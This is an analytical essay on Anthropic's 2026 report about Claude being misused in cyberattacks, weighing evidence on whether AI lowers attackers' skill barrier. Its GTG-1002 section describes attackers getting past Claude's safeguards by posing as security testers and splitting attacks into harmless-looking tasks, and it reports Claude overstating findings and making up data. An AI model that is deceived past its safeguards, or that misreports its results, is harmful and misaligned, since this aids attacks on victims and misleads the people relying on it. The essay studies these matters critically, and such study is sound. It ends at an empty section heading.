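Before the public hears about a case, Anthropic has to notice it, investigate it and decide to share it. Anthropic finds suspicious activity through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources, and it shares what it learns "when relevant". Some cases drop out at each step. An operation that runs many agents for days is probably easier to notice than a criminal who asks for help with one script, and Anthropic may never notice an attacker who hides well.

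Security companies make similar choices about what to publish. *A tale of two cybers*, a study of 700 public threat reports from 2009 to 2018, argued that commercial firms look at only some threats and publish only some of those, favouring unusual techniques and prominent victims and attackers. Of the 629 commercial reports, 82 (13%) discussed attacks on civil society, which includes activists and journalists.

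Selected cases can give a misleading picture of whom a group attacks. The security company SecureWorks found that 36% of the targets in one of the Russian group APT28's phishing campaigns in 2016 belonged to civil society, but only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society. Someone who relied on those reports would have thought that the group rarely targeted civil society.

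Anthropic's selection differs somewhat from that of security companies, since its hacktivist case is about political parties and think tanks, which those companies have less reason to write about. But Anthropic's preference for the "most notable and novel" activity is close to the preference for unusual techniques that the researchers described. An attack in which Claude only saved a criminal twenty minutes of work would not qualify, even if that is the most common way AI helps criminals.

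### The missing base rate

A base rate is how common something is in the whole population the examples come from. In *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, an article for the cybersecurity news site The Record, Martin (2026) wrote that security experts had largely applauded Anthropic's report. But he added that the report "notably doesn't share broader figures" on the scale of misuse Anthropic detects.

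Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That total covers every kind of violation, including breaches of its rules on where people may use Claude, and Anthropic gave no separate figure for cyberattacks. Readers therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic chose the published operations from fifty serious cases or fifty thousand. A separate Anthropic study covers a broader group of 832 accounts that the company banned for cyber misuse, but it still includes only people Anthropic caught.

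Even a complete list of known cases would be hard to interpret. Mengesha and colleagues explain that raw counts of AI incidents mix together how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how likely someone is to notice and report the harm. For cyberattacks, this could be written as:

reported cases = attackers using AI × share who cause serious harm × share of those whom someone catches and reports

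Suppose 10,000 attackers use AI, 1% of them cause serious harm, and investigators catch and report 10% of those who do. That gives 10 reported cases. The number would rise to 20 if twice as many attackers used AI, if the share who cause serious harm doubled, or if investigators caught and reported twice the share of them. Only the second change would suggest that AI had become more useful to the average attacker.

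*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper about insuring AI agents, gives the same warning about Anthropic's ban figures, because companies that invest more in detection find more violations. If Anthropic's next report contains twice as many cases, the company's investigators may just have become better at finding them.

Researchers who look beyond Anthropic face this problem too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February 2026 that AI was contributing to faster and larger attacks, but that its effect on how often attacks happen was still unknown. A recorded increase in attacks could also be due to better detection.

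### No attacker without AI

Uplift is a comparison, but Anthropic did not compare any of its attackers with a similar one who worked without AI. In SaferAI's report, Murray and colleagues defined "volume uplift", which covers only the number of attacks, as a fraction:

volume uplift = (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, with AI) ÷ (attempts per attacker × number of attackers, without AI)

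A single attacker's volume uplift is the number of targets it attacked with AI divided by the number it could have attacked in the same time without AI. Anthropic reported that GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days, but not how many it could have attacked without AI. The uplift was tenfold if it could have attacked only three in that time with older tools, but twofold if an ordinary script could have attacked fifteen.

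Anthropic relied on its own judgement that such campaigns would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. Its investigators may well be right, but they did not explain how they reached this estimate. A comparison with the previous year also includes the effects of changes other than AI, such as the leak of the iPhone exploits that appear in GTG-20006's toolkit.

Better comparisons may be possible. GTG-50020 previously attacked hotel-booking platforms, so investigators with records of those attacks could compare its pace before and after it adopted AI. They could also compare ShinyHunters affiliates who used AI with affiliates who did not during the same months. But the criminals who adopted AI first might have been more skilled or ambitious than the rest. Anthropic did not measure how skilled the attackers were before they used AI, so readers cannot correct for this difference.

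### The attacks that failed

Anthropic gave few figures for failed attempts. The hacktivist case is an exception, as Anthropic reported internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. GTG-10007 targeted roughly fifty organisations, and Anthropic described successful intrusions at three but did not say whether there were others.

Counting failures is especially important when AI makes attempts easier. An attacker who targets ten times as many organisations and breaks into twice as many does more damage, even though each attempt is much less likely to work. A list of victims shows the extra damage but not the lower success rate.

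The hacktivist's success rate of one in three is also hard to judge without a comparison. A skilled person working without AI might have got into half of the same organisations, or only two of them. Anthropic called the 42 organisations "tracked target entities", so the hacktivist may not have seriously attacked all of them.

The cases also leave out attackers who got nowhere, which is a larger gap. A beginner who asked Claude to help rob a bank and gave up after a refusal or useless advice would not appear in a collection of notable operations. If this happens to most beginners, lack of skill still stops most of them, even if a few succeed. Anthropic's cyber chapter contains no figures for how often Claude refused requests or made mistakes.

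### What Anthropic could see

Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other companies' models or with models on their own computers. It also relied on the attackers' word for some details, and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate what they can do to a victim. For example, Anthropic reported the ShinyHunters affiliates' claim that they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in the homes of one energy company's customers, but did not say that anyone had confirmed it.

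Anthropic mainly sees Claude users, so its cases may also make attackers who use AI look less professional than they are. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the Cisco researcher Tiffany Saade said that a Chinese state group would do better to build its own system than to use Claude, because large American AI companies are likely to notice misuse. If the most careful attackers agree, they will be missing from Anthropic's cases.

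The cases may also understate how much AI can help attackers, because the intrusions did not involve Anthropic's stronger models, Fable and Mythos. An attacker with full use of a stronger model might need less skill or finish more of the work without help. But Anthropic said that safeguards greatly reduce Mythos's ability to perform harmful cyber tasks, so the danger from stronger models depends partly on how well such safeguards hold. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, though some may have gone undetected.

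### A publisher that sells the product

Anthropic sells Claude, and a story in which Claude does the work of a team of hackers advertises its abilities. *Anthropic Cyberattack Report Sparks Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI about Anthropic's November 2025 report, argued that AI companies sometimes promote their products by emphasising the harm those products can do. Anthropic ended that report by arguing that the abilities attackers had misused also made Claude crucial for defence.

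Some critics also suspected a political motive. The Stack reported that Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of scaring people with dubious studies so that regulation would eliminate open-source models. Meta released its own open models, so LeCun was not neutral either.

Anthropic also has reasons not to disclose misuse. Few companies want customers to read that a criminal used their product to steal children's data. Martin quoted David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google. He warned that some coverage would blame Claude without mentioning that the public knew about the misuse only because Anthropic had investigated and disclosed it. He added that companies will stop making such disclosures if nobody rewards or requires them.

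Anthropic's commercial interest is more likely to affect its choice of cases and wording than the basic facts it reports. Inventing a break-in would be risky because victims, governments and companies such as Microsoft could contradict it. Choosing the fastest breach as an example or putting a sweeping heading above it is much less risky. Readers therefore have more reason to trust Anthropic's account of particular events than its general conclusions about attackers.

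### The dispute over GTG-1002

Critics raised many of these objections in November 2025, after Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002, a group it described as Chinese and state-sponsored. The group had used Claude Code against roughly thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a "handful" of successful intrusions.

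Anthropic estimated that AI had carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a weakness, writing an exploit and getting into a network, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimated that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

The percentage covers the attacks but not the preparation. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told CyberScoop that building the agent framework was the hardest part and that people had done it. Klein also estimated that the campaign would have taken a team of about ten without AI. That estimate fits the higher percentage, because a person who does only 10% of the work can do ten times as much.

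However, that calculation assumes that all of Claude's work was useful. Anthropic reported that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made up data. Claude claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. The time Claude spent on false findings counts towards its share of the work but saved the attackers no labour. The 80% to 90% figure may therefore exaggerate how much labour AI saved.

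Critics most often complained about missing evidence. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont pointed out that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let defenders recognise an attack. Toby Murray (2025) explained in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organisations needed these indicators to check whether the same group had attacked them. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others.

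Anthropic corrected its announcement a day after publishing it. It had first written that the attack made thousands of requests per second, and it changed this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second, which is still faster than a person can work.

Other critics doubted that Claude could have worked so well. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* quoted Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who refused to believe that attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Anthropic said the attackers had pretended to be security testers and divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless. This explains how they could get past Claude's safeguards, but not how often they succeeded.

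Beaumont also objected that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders already had ways to detect them. This is a fair objection to the idea that AI had invented a new kind of attack, but it is weak against the claim about resources, since the resources needed for attacks with familiar tools can still fall.

Critics also pointed to the low number of successes, which Toby Murray suggested might be explained by Claude's false findings. But many of the targets were large companies and government agencies, which may be hard for anyone to break into. Without knowing how a human team would have done against the same thirty organisations, critics could not show that AI had performed badly, and Anthropic could not show how much it had helped.

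### What Anthropic answered in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published indicators, including network addresses and web domains, for most of its cyber cases. Martin credited the company with including these and with analysing several campaigns in depth, unlike OpenAI in similar reporting. Anthropic also conceded that the attacks were familiar, as Beaumont had argued about GTG-1002.

The indicators help outsiders check that an attack happened and look for more victims, but they reveal little about uplift.

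After the GTG-1002 report, Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, asked for more detail. Easterly wrote that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, how the agents had worked together, where the model had hallucinated, how often people had intervened or how reliable the results were.

Anthropic's 2026 report explains fairly well how the agents worked together. It describes several workflows step by step and lists the reusable instructions that attackers wrote for them. Anthropic described how widely human involvement varied but did not count how often people stepped in. The report still gives no error rates or comparison with standard tools.

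The missing error rates matter because in 2025 Anthropic called Claude's false findings an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The operations that ran for hours or days with little supervision suggest this obstacle has shrunk. But GTG-50020 retested its agents' findings and GTG-10007 told its agents to provide evidence, so both groups apparently still expected mistakes. A large fall in the error rate would help beginners most, since they are the least able to recognise a false finding.

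## What does other evidence say about AI and attacker skill?

In June 2026, three months before its report on misuse, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study of 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. The study covers many more attackers than the later report and estimates each one's skill. Researchers outside Anthropic have run experiments with beginners, tested AI agents on hacking tasks, compared AI misuse with records of real breaches and read what criminals write to each other about AI.

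### The 832 banned accounts

Anthropic found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. The researchers included only accounts with enough detail to show how the attackers worked, which left out some that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse that year. They summarized each account's activity and matched the methods to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, which sorts attack techniques under 14 tactics. The tactics are the attacker's immediate aims, such as getting in, hiding or stealing data. For example, phishing is a technique for getting in. Account discovery, which means listing the user accounts on a system, usually comes after the attacker is inside.

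The researchers recorded 13,873 uses of AI for a technique. In some, Claude wrote code for the attacker to run, and in others it carried out the technique itself. The most common purpose was writing malware, and 560 of the 832 accounts (67.3%) used AI for it. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, or getting from one machine to others inside a victim's network.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a shorter account of the study, found that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Anthropic attributed the small gap to AI, which can now do highly technical work for people who lack the skill. Guru and colleagues added that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-resourced operation five years earlier.

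### What a count of techniques measures

The count measures how many different things an attacker tried to do with AI, not how difficult they were or whether they worked. Someone who asks Claude to disguise a file and then to collect documents from a computer has used two techniques, even if both attempts fail, while an attacker who spends a month on one very difficult exploit may have used only one.

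Guru and colleagues themselves showed that this count is a poor guide to danger. GTG-1002, the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign, used 30 techniques and received the maximum risk score of 100, but several accounts that the researchers rated low-risk used more. So the fact that beginners use nearly as many techniques as experts does not show that AI has made them nearly as capable.

How the researchers chose accounts may also have narrowed the gap. A beginner who asked two questions and gave up would probably not have left enough detail to be included, so the least skilled attackers in the study are likely to be unusually persistent. The study also has no figures for how many techniques these attackers used before they had AI.

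The skill grades are also uncertain. Claude assigned them by looking at each attacker's prompts and use of tools. The grades reflected the operator's skill, but also how much expertise the work required, how customised the tools were and how deep the attacker's capabilities went. An AI model may have supplied much of that expertise and built the tools, so a beginner with a good agent could receive a high grade. That would make it harder to see how much AI had helped beginners.

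### The rise in medium-risk attackers

The study's most striking result is that the share of attackers rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. The rating comes from a score of up to 100 points, which has three parts:

- up to 35 points for the attacker, including intent, technical sophistication and efforts to avoid detection;
- up to 35 points for how far the model could help with the requested harm, and for the way the attacker used it, with coding agents and direct software access scoring highest;
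- up to 30 points for the actual or potential consequences.

Risk formulas often multiply such parts, so a zero in any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues added them instead because they wanted to find cases that deserved defenders' attention even when some information was missing. An attacker who builds working malware but has no known victim can still score highly. The researchers warned that the scores do not predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise to 56% does not show that more attacks succeeded.

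Almost all of the increase was from low to medium risk. In a slightly smaller version of the dataset, with 793 attackers, fewer than 1% were in the high or critical categories. Guru and colleagues acknowledged that better detection may have contributed to the rise.

The share could also have risen if more skilled attackers had started using Claude, since technical sophistication adds points. That is probably not the main explanation, because the ranking of attackers barely changed when the researchers removed technical sophistication from the score. They wrote that more low- and mid-skill attackers were using AI in live operations, which directly supports the claim about skill. But they did not say how many, or how many of the 54 accounts that used AI for lateral movement belonged to unskilled people.

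Anthropic also reported that AI use for account discovery rose 8.9% between the two halves of the year, while AI-assisted phishing fell 8.6%. These figures compare how often each technique occurred in the study's records, not how much phishing took place worldwide or how many networks attackers entered. Anthropic did not explain whether the changes were relative or in percentage points. A relative increase of 8.9% would raise a 10% share to about 10.9%, while an increase of 8.9 percentage points would raise it to 18.9%.

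In its shorter account, Anthropic interpreted these changes as attackers using AI in later stages of their operations. In the full study, it called the shift "subtle". The median attacker used AI for 16 techniques in each half of the year, and attackers mostly used it in the early stages throughout the year.

The study is useful background for the September report but doesn't independently confirm it. Anthropic based both on what it could see of its own users, and the periods they cover overlap by about four months.

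### AI misuse and real breaches

The US telecoms company Verizon had the 793-attacker version of Anthropic's data and could compare it with what happened to victims. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* covers more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, using information from almost a hundred contributors, including investigators, police forces and insurers.

Verizon first checked whether attackers were using AI for anything unusual. It counted how many malicious programs and hacking tools in MITRE's catalogue already used each technique that attackers sought AI help with. The median was 55, and fewer than 2.5% of the AI uses involved a technique with one known example or none. Most attackers were asking AI for help with things that dozens of existing tools could do.

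A beginner can still benefit from that help, because AI can adapt code to a particular victim and explain how to run it. Verizon concluded that AI was making known techniques available to less sophisticated attackers. But it did not break down its results by attacker skill, and the results would look much the same if experts were using AI to save time on routine work.

The breach records show little sign that AI made phishing more successful. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into a network, yet its share of breaches was 16%, the same as the year before. Verizon suggested that AI might help inexperienced groups write better English without fooling more employees. Its data would not capture any increase in fraud against individuals.

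The figures for software flaws fit Anthropic's claim better. Exploiting flaws made up 32% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting in, and it became the most common way into victims' networks, at 31% of breaches. But organisations were also fixing flaws more slowly, which could have let attackers in more often without any help from AI. They fully fixed 26% of the critical flaws Verizon tracked, down from 38%, and the median time to do so rose from 32 days to 43.

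Timing limits what the breach data can show about the September cases. Verizon's records end in November 2025, just before the period Anthropic covered.

### Beginners with and without AI

Experiments can provide the comparison missing from both Anthropic's and Verizon's data. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at the research organisation RAND for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). The researchers randomly assigned 157 people at different skill levels to work with or without AI. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average, so a large difference in their results is likely to come from AI.

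Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of tasks leading to a complete attack. The AI models included GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with technical experience. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

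The 18-point gain fits the claim about skill, but most of the trial's estimates, including those for completing whole chains, were not statistically significant. A gain of this size can be inconclusive in a small trial. If 20 of 40 novices with AI finished a task and 13 of 40 without it did, the difference would be 17.5 points, yet chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than one time in ten. The trial is too small to confirm or rule out a substantial benefit for novices.

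AI helped novices most with the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues called this "onboarding" uplift, because AI seemed to give people some basic skills, or enough motivation to keep going. Many would-be attackers may give up at this early stage, so helping them past it could increase the number of attackers even if most get stuck later.

Among people who completed a challenge in the trial, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster, though these differences were not statistically significant either. They are weak evidence about skill because the comparison included only people who finished. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those needed at least three follow-ups, so novices might have done better with a model that refused less.

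In a large hacking contest, by contrast, the advantage of teams using AI was greatest among elite teams. IT Brief's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports that the training company Hack The Box compared 120 teams that used AI agents with 958 that did not, over three days and 36 challenges. Overall, AI-assisted teams completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as the others. Among elite teams the ratio was as high as 4.1, while less skilled teams had weaker results.

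The teams in the contest were not randomly assigned, so some of the elite teams' advantage may have come from the people rather than the AI. The best teams with agents may also have been the ones that had spent months building them. But experts may gain more from an agent, which can do many hours of work, because they notice its mistakes sooner.

In *Skill or Shortcut*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) analyzed six years of data from Carnegie Mellon University's online security competitions and concluded that students can now get the right answer without building the skill. In 2026, the median time to solve a first hard challenge was five minutes. They also found that improvement rates differed by 43 points between students who competed before AI and those who competed after it.

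This result separates two meanings of "lowering the skill barrier", because AI may let a beginner complete a task without making them any better at it. That is enough for an attacker if the AI can also do the next task, but not if the AI fails and the attacker has to take over. The data are observational, so other changes in who entered the competitions could explain part of the gap.

People can also learn from working with AI. *Bridging Expertise Gaps* (2025) tested participants on defensive tasks and found that they improved most at detecting intrusions, where they had little experience with the type of data. The model pointed out relevant features and explained them when people needed it. An attacker facing an unfamiliar network could use the same kind of help, although the experiment did not test attacks.

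### When an agent does the whole task

RAND's trial mostly reflects how people used AI in 2025, when they typed questions into a chatbot and carried out the answers themselves. A few months later, some of the same researchers gave the challenges to AI agents, using Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 models (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every challenge, each in under an hour, including the ones that almost no one had finished in eight hours with a chatbot. The AI fees for all the challenges totaled less than $20.

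The researchers' instructions contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and they stepped in only when a process froze. They concluded that anyone who can install Claude Code could now do the same. This is much better evidence for Anthropic's claim about skill than a count of techniques, because the researchers deliberately contributed little and people with more knowledge had failed at the same tasks.

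The follow-up did not repeat the randomised trial with new beginners. The researchers ran the agents themselves, and they knew that every challenge had a solution. A real beginner may not know whether to let an agent continue or to give up on a target. At least one model also built on another model's progress on the same system, which saved it time and money. The same run might have taken longer and cost more on an untouched system.

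More importantly, nobody was defending the systems, whereas staff at a real company might notice the agent and lock it out. Sperisen and colleagues therefore called for tests with active defenders. But they thought it reasonable to assume that novices could exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now".

AISI's tests also suggest that the 2025 trial is out of date. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, GPT-5.5 has since passed an average of 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks. Opus 4.7 passed 48.6%. Some attackers in Anthropic's report used models from the same family as Opus 4.7.

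AISI also tracks the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold per year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than the trend predicted. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that a newer Mythos model was the first to complete all of AISI's simulated network attacks.

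These tests measure what a model can do without a person, so they don't directly measure how much a beginner gains from using one. They show that the technical work left for the operator is shrinking. But the simulated attacks start after the attacker has access to the network, and the tester chooses the target.

Attackers may soon get similar abilities from models that no company monitors. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, performed about as well on cyber tasks as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released five months earlier. In 2025 the gap between open-weight models and the best models was six to ten months.

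### What criminals write about AI

If AI had already removed the skill barrier for most criminals, beginners on criminal forums should be describing their successes. For *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime* (2026), Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for such accounts in 97,895 forum threads that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025. Two researchers closely analysed about 3,200 of the threads, and one read more than 20,000 further discussions.

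The researchers found that AI coding tools mostly helped people who already had some skill, and mostly with ordinary programming. Experienced users wrote that people need to know what to ask for and how to spot mistakes. Beginners asked for access to chatbots that would discuss crime, but the researchers saw no significant evidence that these tools had taught them to hack or helped them build working malware. The researchers also found no credible account of someone using AI to discover a new vulnerability.

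This is partly because many cybercriminals could already download scripts or rent services before AI, so they needed little technical skill. For a beginner, a tested script is often more useful than new AI-written code they cannot fix.

Safeguards also made AI less useful to beginners. From late 2024, forum users complained that ways around the safeguards usually worked for only a few days or a week. Many newcomers also wanted to belong to a community of hackers, which a chatbot could not offer.

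Hughes and colleagues later extended their data to July 2026 and analysed another 575 threads. From January, forum users widely adopted Claude for coding, much as legitimate programmers did. Beginners still complained that they could not get useful results without expertise, and people mostly used agents for tedious administrative work. But the researchers also found strong demand for "skills", reusable instruction files like those GTG-20006 used. If experts sell their methods in this form, beginners may gain more from AI than they did in 2025.

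The study covered only forums open to anyone, so it provides little evidence about private groups, state services or people who work alone and don't talk about it. The hacktivist in Anthropic's report may never have posted on an open forum. Bitsight found the ready-made attack tool MONST3R-AI on a restricted forum, a kind the study could not cover. People with a profitable new method also have a reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues replied that, if AI were working well for many criminals, a market in tools and guides should have appeared on the open forums too.

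They did find substantial use of AI in fraud, fake social media accounts and spam websites. Criminals in these businesses already relied on automation and used AI to produce more content. That supports the claim that AI reduces labour, but it has little to do with the skill needed to break into a network.

### An attacker who got stuck

Amazon's investigators had unusually good evidence about one attacker's skill because the attacker left plans, notes and code on a public server. According to AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 FortiGate devices in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February 2026. These devices protect company networks and let employees connect from outside. The attacker found devices with login pages exposed to the internet and tried commonly reused passwords.

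AI helped the attacker at every stage. It wrote attack plans and so many custom tools that AWS would normally have suspected a well-resourced development team. At several organisations, the attacker compromised the central system that manages employees' accounts. The attacker also gave an AI model a map of one victim's systems and some working passwords, then asked it for a plan to reach more machines.

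Yet AWS rated the attacker's own ability as low to medium. The attacker could run standard tools but could not compile custom exploits, work out why an exploit had failed or adapt when a network differed from the plan. The notes recorded repeated failures against systems that were up to date or had closed the connections the attack needed. The attacker usually moved on to an easier victim.

In this case, AI reduced the need for resources more than the need for skill. It let one person or a few people work at a scale that once took a larger team. It also got a person of limited ability further into some networks than they would probably have got alone. But AI did not supply the skill the attacker still needed against victims with good basic security.

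This case has the same limits as the cases Anthropic selected. It is still better evidence about skill than the hacktivist case, because AWS could compare what the attacker achieved with a record of what the attacker could not do.

### Where the evidence agrees and conflicts

The studies show most consistently that AI saves labour. With AI, forum users save time on programming, elite teams in the contest completed more tasks, and the FortiGate attacker produced a team's worth of tools. Verizon's comparison with existing tools, the forum discussions and Anthropic's own description of its cases also indicate that attackers mainly use AI for familiar techniques.

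The evidence is mixed on who benefits most. The RAND trial weakly suggests that beginners do, whereas the contest and the forums suggest that experts do. Earlier work by Cisco's Talos also favours experts, since it found that novices had limited success with AI-made tools. Differences between the tasks may explain some of this. Beginners have the most to gain on easy tasks that experts could already do, but they would not know how to supervise AI on the harder tasks where experts can use it.

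There is a larger conflict between what AI agents can do and what criminals appear to be doing with them. By April 2026 agents could solve RAND's challenges with almost no expert guidance, but beginners on the forums were still complaining in the months up to July. Criminals may need time to adopt the new tools. They also face safeguards and defenders that were absent or less important in the laboratory, and they have to choose a target and make money from it.

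The evidence from 2025 should not settle the question for late 2026. In the RAND trial, a chatbot explained each step but left beginners to carry it out, and most could not finish a difficult attack. An agent does much of that work for them. Researchers could test how much this helps by giving randomly chosen beginners a current agent and asking them to attack an actively defended network.

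## How did the security press and analysts interpret the claim?

Journalists began covering Anthropic's report the day it came out. Most summarised it, and few asked anyone outside the company whether AI had made up for attackers' lack of skill. The summaries differ because Anthropic's thesis combines claims about skill, labour, cost and targets, and outlets led with different ones. Some articles changed details, often in ways that made the attackers look less skilled than Anthropic described.

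### Skill or labour?

On 10 September, CyberScoop and the technology news site SiliconANGLE ran almost the same headline about small actors running state-level hacking campaigns, but their articles open with different claims. CyberScoop wrote in its first sentence that AI has removed the "skill advantage" that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. In *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns*, Riley (2026) wrote for SiliconANGLE that AI has "absorbed the labor" that used to set state-backed teams apart.

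Riley's version is closer to the passage both were summarising, in which Anthropic wrote that AI had collapsed a "labor and tooling gap".

CyberScoop took the claim about skill from Anthropic, which mentioned "specialist knowledge" in the same passage and a lower "skill threshold" near the end of the chapter. But lowering a threshold is a smaller change than removing an advantage, and CyberScoop led with Anthropic's boldest claim.

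*Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, an Associated Press story on the website of the local radio station WDBO, reported that elaborate cyberattacks "no longer require sophisticated skills". Anthropic wrote in its heading that they no longer require "sophisticated attackers", which could mean skilled people or well-funded organisations. The AP's paraphrase includes only the first meaning, skill.

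Other journalists reported both parts of the claim. Martin wrote in The Record that Anthropic said AI reduces the labour and expertise needed for complex campaigns, and that the company relied particularly on the hacktivist's campaign to show this. CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports* also mentioned expertise and resources. Neither article discussed which cases support which part.

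### Cheaper attacks and more victims

The Next Web covered the cyber cases under the subheading "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". It said AI had "narrowed" the gap between state hackers and lone operators, whereas Anthropic wrote "collapsed". "Narrowed" fits the evidence better, because the criminals and the hacktivist showed far less ability to stay hidden than the best state hackers.

CircleID also emphasised that the attacks were familiar but their economics were changing. It reported Anthropic's caveats more carefully than the other news summaries did. CyberScoop and the AP quoted the company's statement that the cases "aren't typical misuse", but CircleID said explicitly that they are not a representative sample. It added that people generally still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

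CircleID made Anthropic's account look better confirmed than it is. It wrote that Microsoft had "independently documented" activity related to the Russian hotel attacks, but Microsoft had thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for collaborating on the investigation.

Fortune's article, *Anthropic report says AI agents could make more companies worth hacking* (Shao, 2026), focused on the victims. Shao explained that skilled hackers used to choose valuable targets because a successful attack took so much effort, whereas with AI agents, attacking less obvious targets takes little extra time or work. This is a fair account of Anthropic's economic argument, but Shao's first sentence attributes the wider choice of targets to a fall in the expertise needed. A reduction in the time and work per attack could have the same effect, even if the expertise needed stayed the same.

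Shao also described AI agents as having "genius-level cyber skills" available "at the push of a button". But the attackers in Anthropic's chapter had to steal or buy access to models, set up agent frameworks and write reusable instructions.

None of Shao's hacking examples clearly involves a company that criminals would once have ignored. They include a software provider with at least 200 customers, a victim from which the attacker sought at least $1.5 million, and about thirty AI companies. The article's best example is a fraud case from another chapter. A China-based app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 dating-app personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks. At that scale, a fraudster has less need to pick out the most promising victims. But the studio still hired gig workers for live video calls and other tasks that made the service seem authentic.

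The Next Web reported that Anthropic's Jacob Klein had told Axios that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. A government that watches dissidents already knows which people it cares about. Anthropic's argument about marginal targets therefore applies best to profit-seeking attackers, who have more reason to add victims when attacks become cheaper.

### Overseers, weapons and surveillance

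In a story carried by the Indian news site ThePrint, Reuters focused on how much of the work people still did, reporting that humans were "often overseers rather than hands-on operators". This doesn't show how skilled those people were, because a senior hacker can oversee agents, but so can a beginner who approves whatever the agents suggest.

Reuters left out Anthropic's caveat that a human had directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. It also replaced the words "described in this report" with an ellipsis when quoting Anthropic's statement that AI had carried out or orchestrated a majority of the operations. Those words limit the statement to cases that Anthropic had picked for being notable and new. Without them, it could seem to be about AI-assisted attacks in general.

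Many outlets gave the cyber chapter less attention than other parts of the report. The chapter fills 37 of the 154 pages in the report's PDF, slightly fewer than the chapter on influence campaigns. The AP led with biological research, as did the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*. The Examiner wrote that researchers had used Anthropic's models to develop such weapons, but Anthropic claimed only that the work could support weapons development. According to The Next Web, the company did not assert that the scientists intended harm.

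Axios led with war, spying and repression. Its article, *Anthropic report* (Basu, 2026), listed five cases, none from the cyber chapter, but still concluded that a handful of people can now mount operations that once took "legions of spies, engineers or hackers". "Legions" is much stronger than Anthropic's "teams of operators". Klein estimated that the 2025 Chinese espionage campaign would have needed about ten people without AI.

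The cases on Basu's list are better evidence about engineering labour than about hacking skill. In one, a consultant in Mali used Claude to do most of the engineering on a system that could monitor 25 million phones. That is a lot of software for one person to build, but Anthropic believed that the consultant worked with Mali's state intelligence service, so he was not a lone operator in the way the hacktivist may have been. In another, a group in Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and one of its rocket tests apparently failed. AI can therefore help a small team attempt an ambitious project without ensuring that it succeeds.

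The Next Web described another surveillance case, which is better evidence about labour than most of the hacking cases. A religious affairs intelligence unit in China had shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. Anthropic gave a rough before-and-after comparison for this unit but not for any of the hackers. However, the comparison involves state analysts and does not show that an untrained person could do their work.

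### How details changed in the retelling

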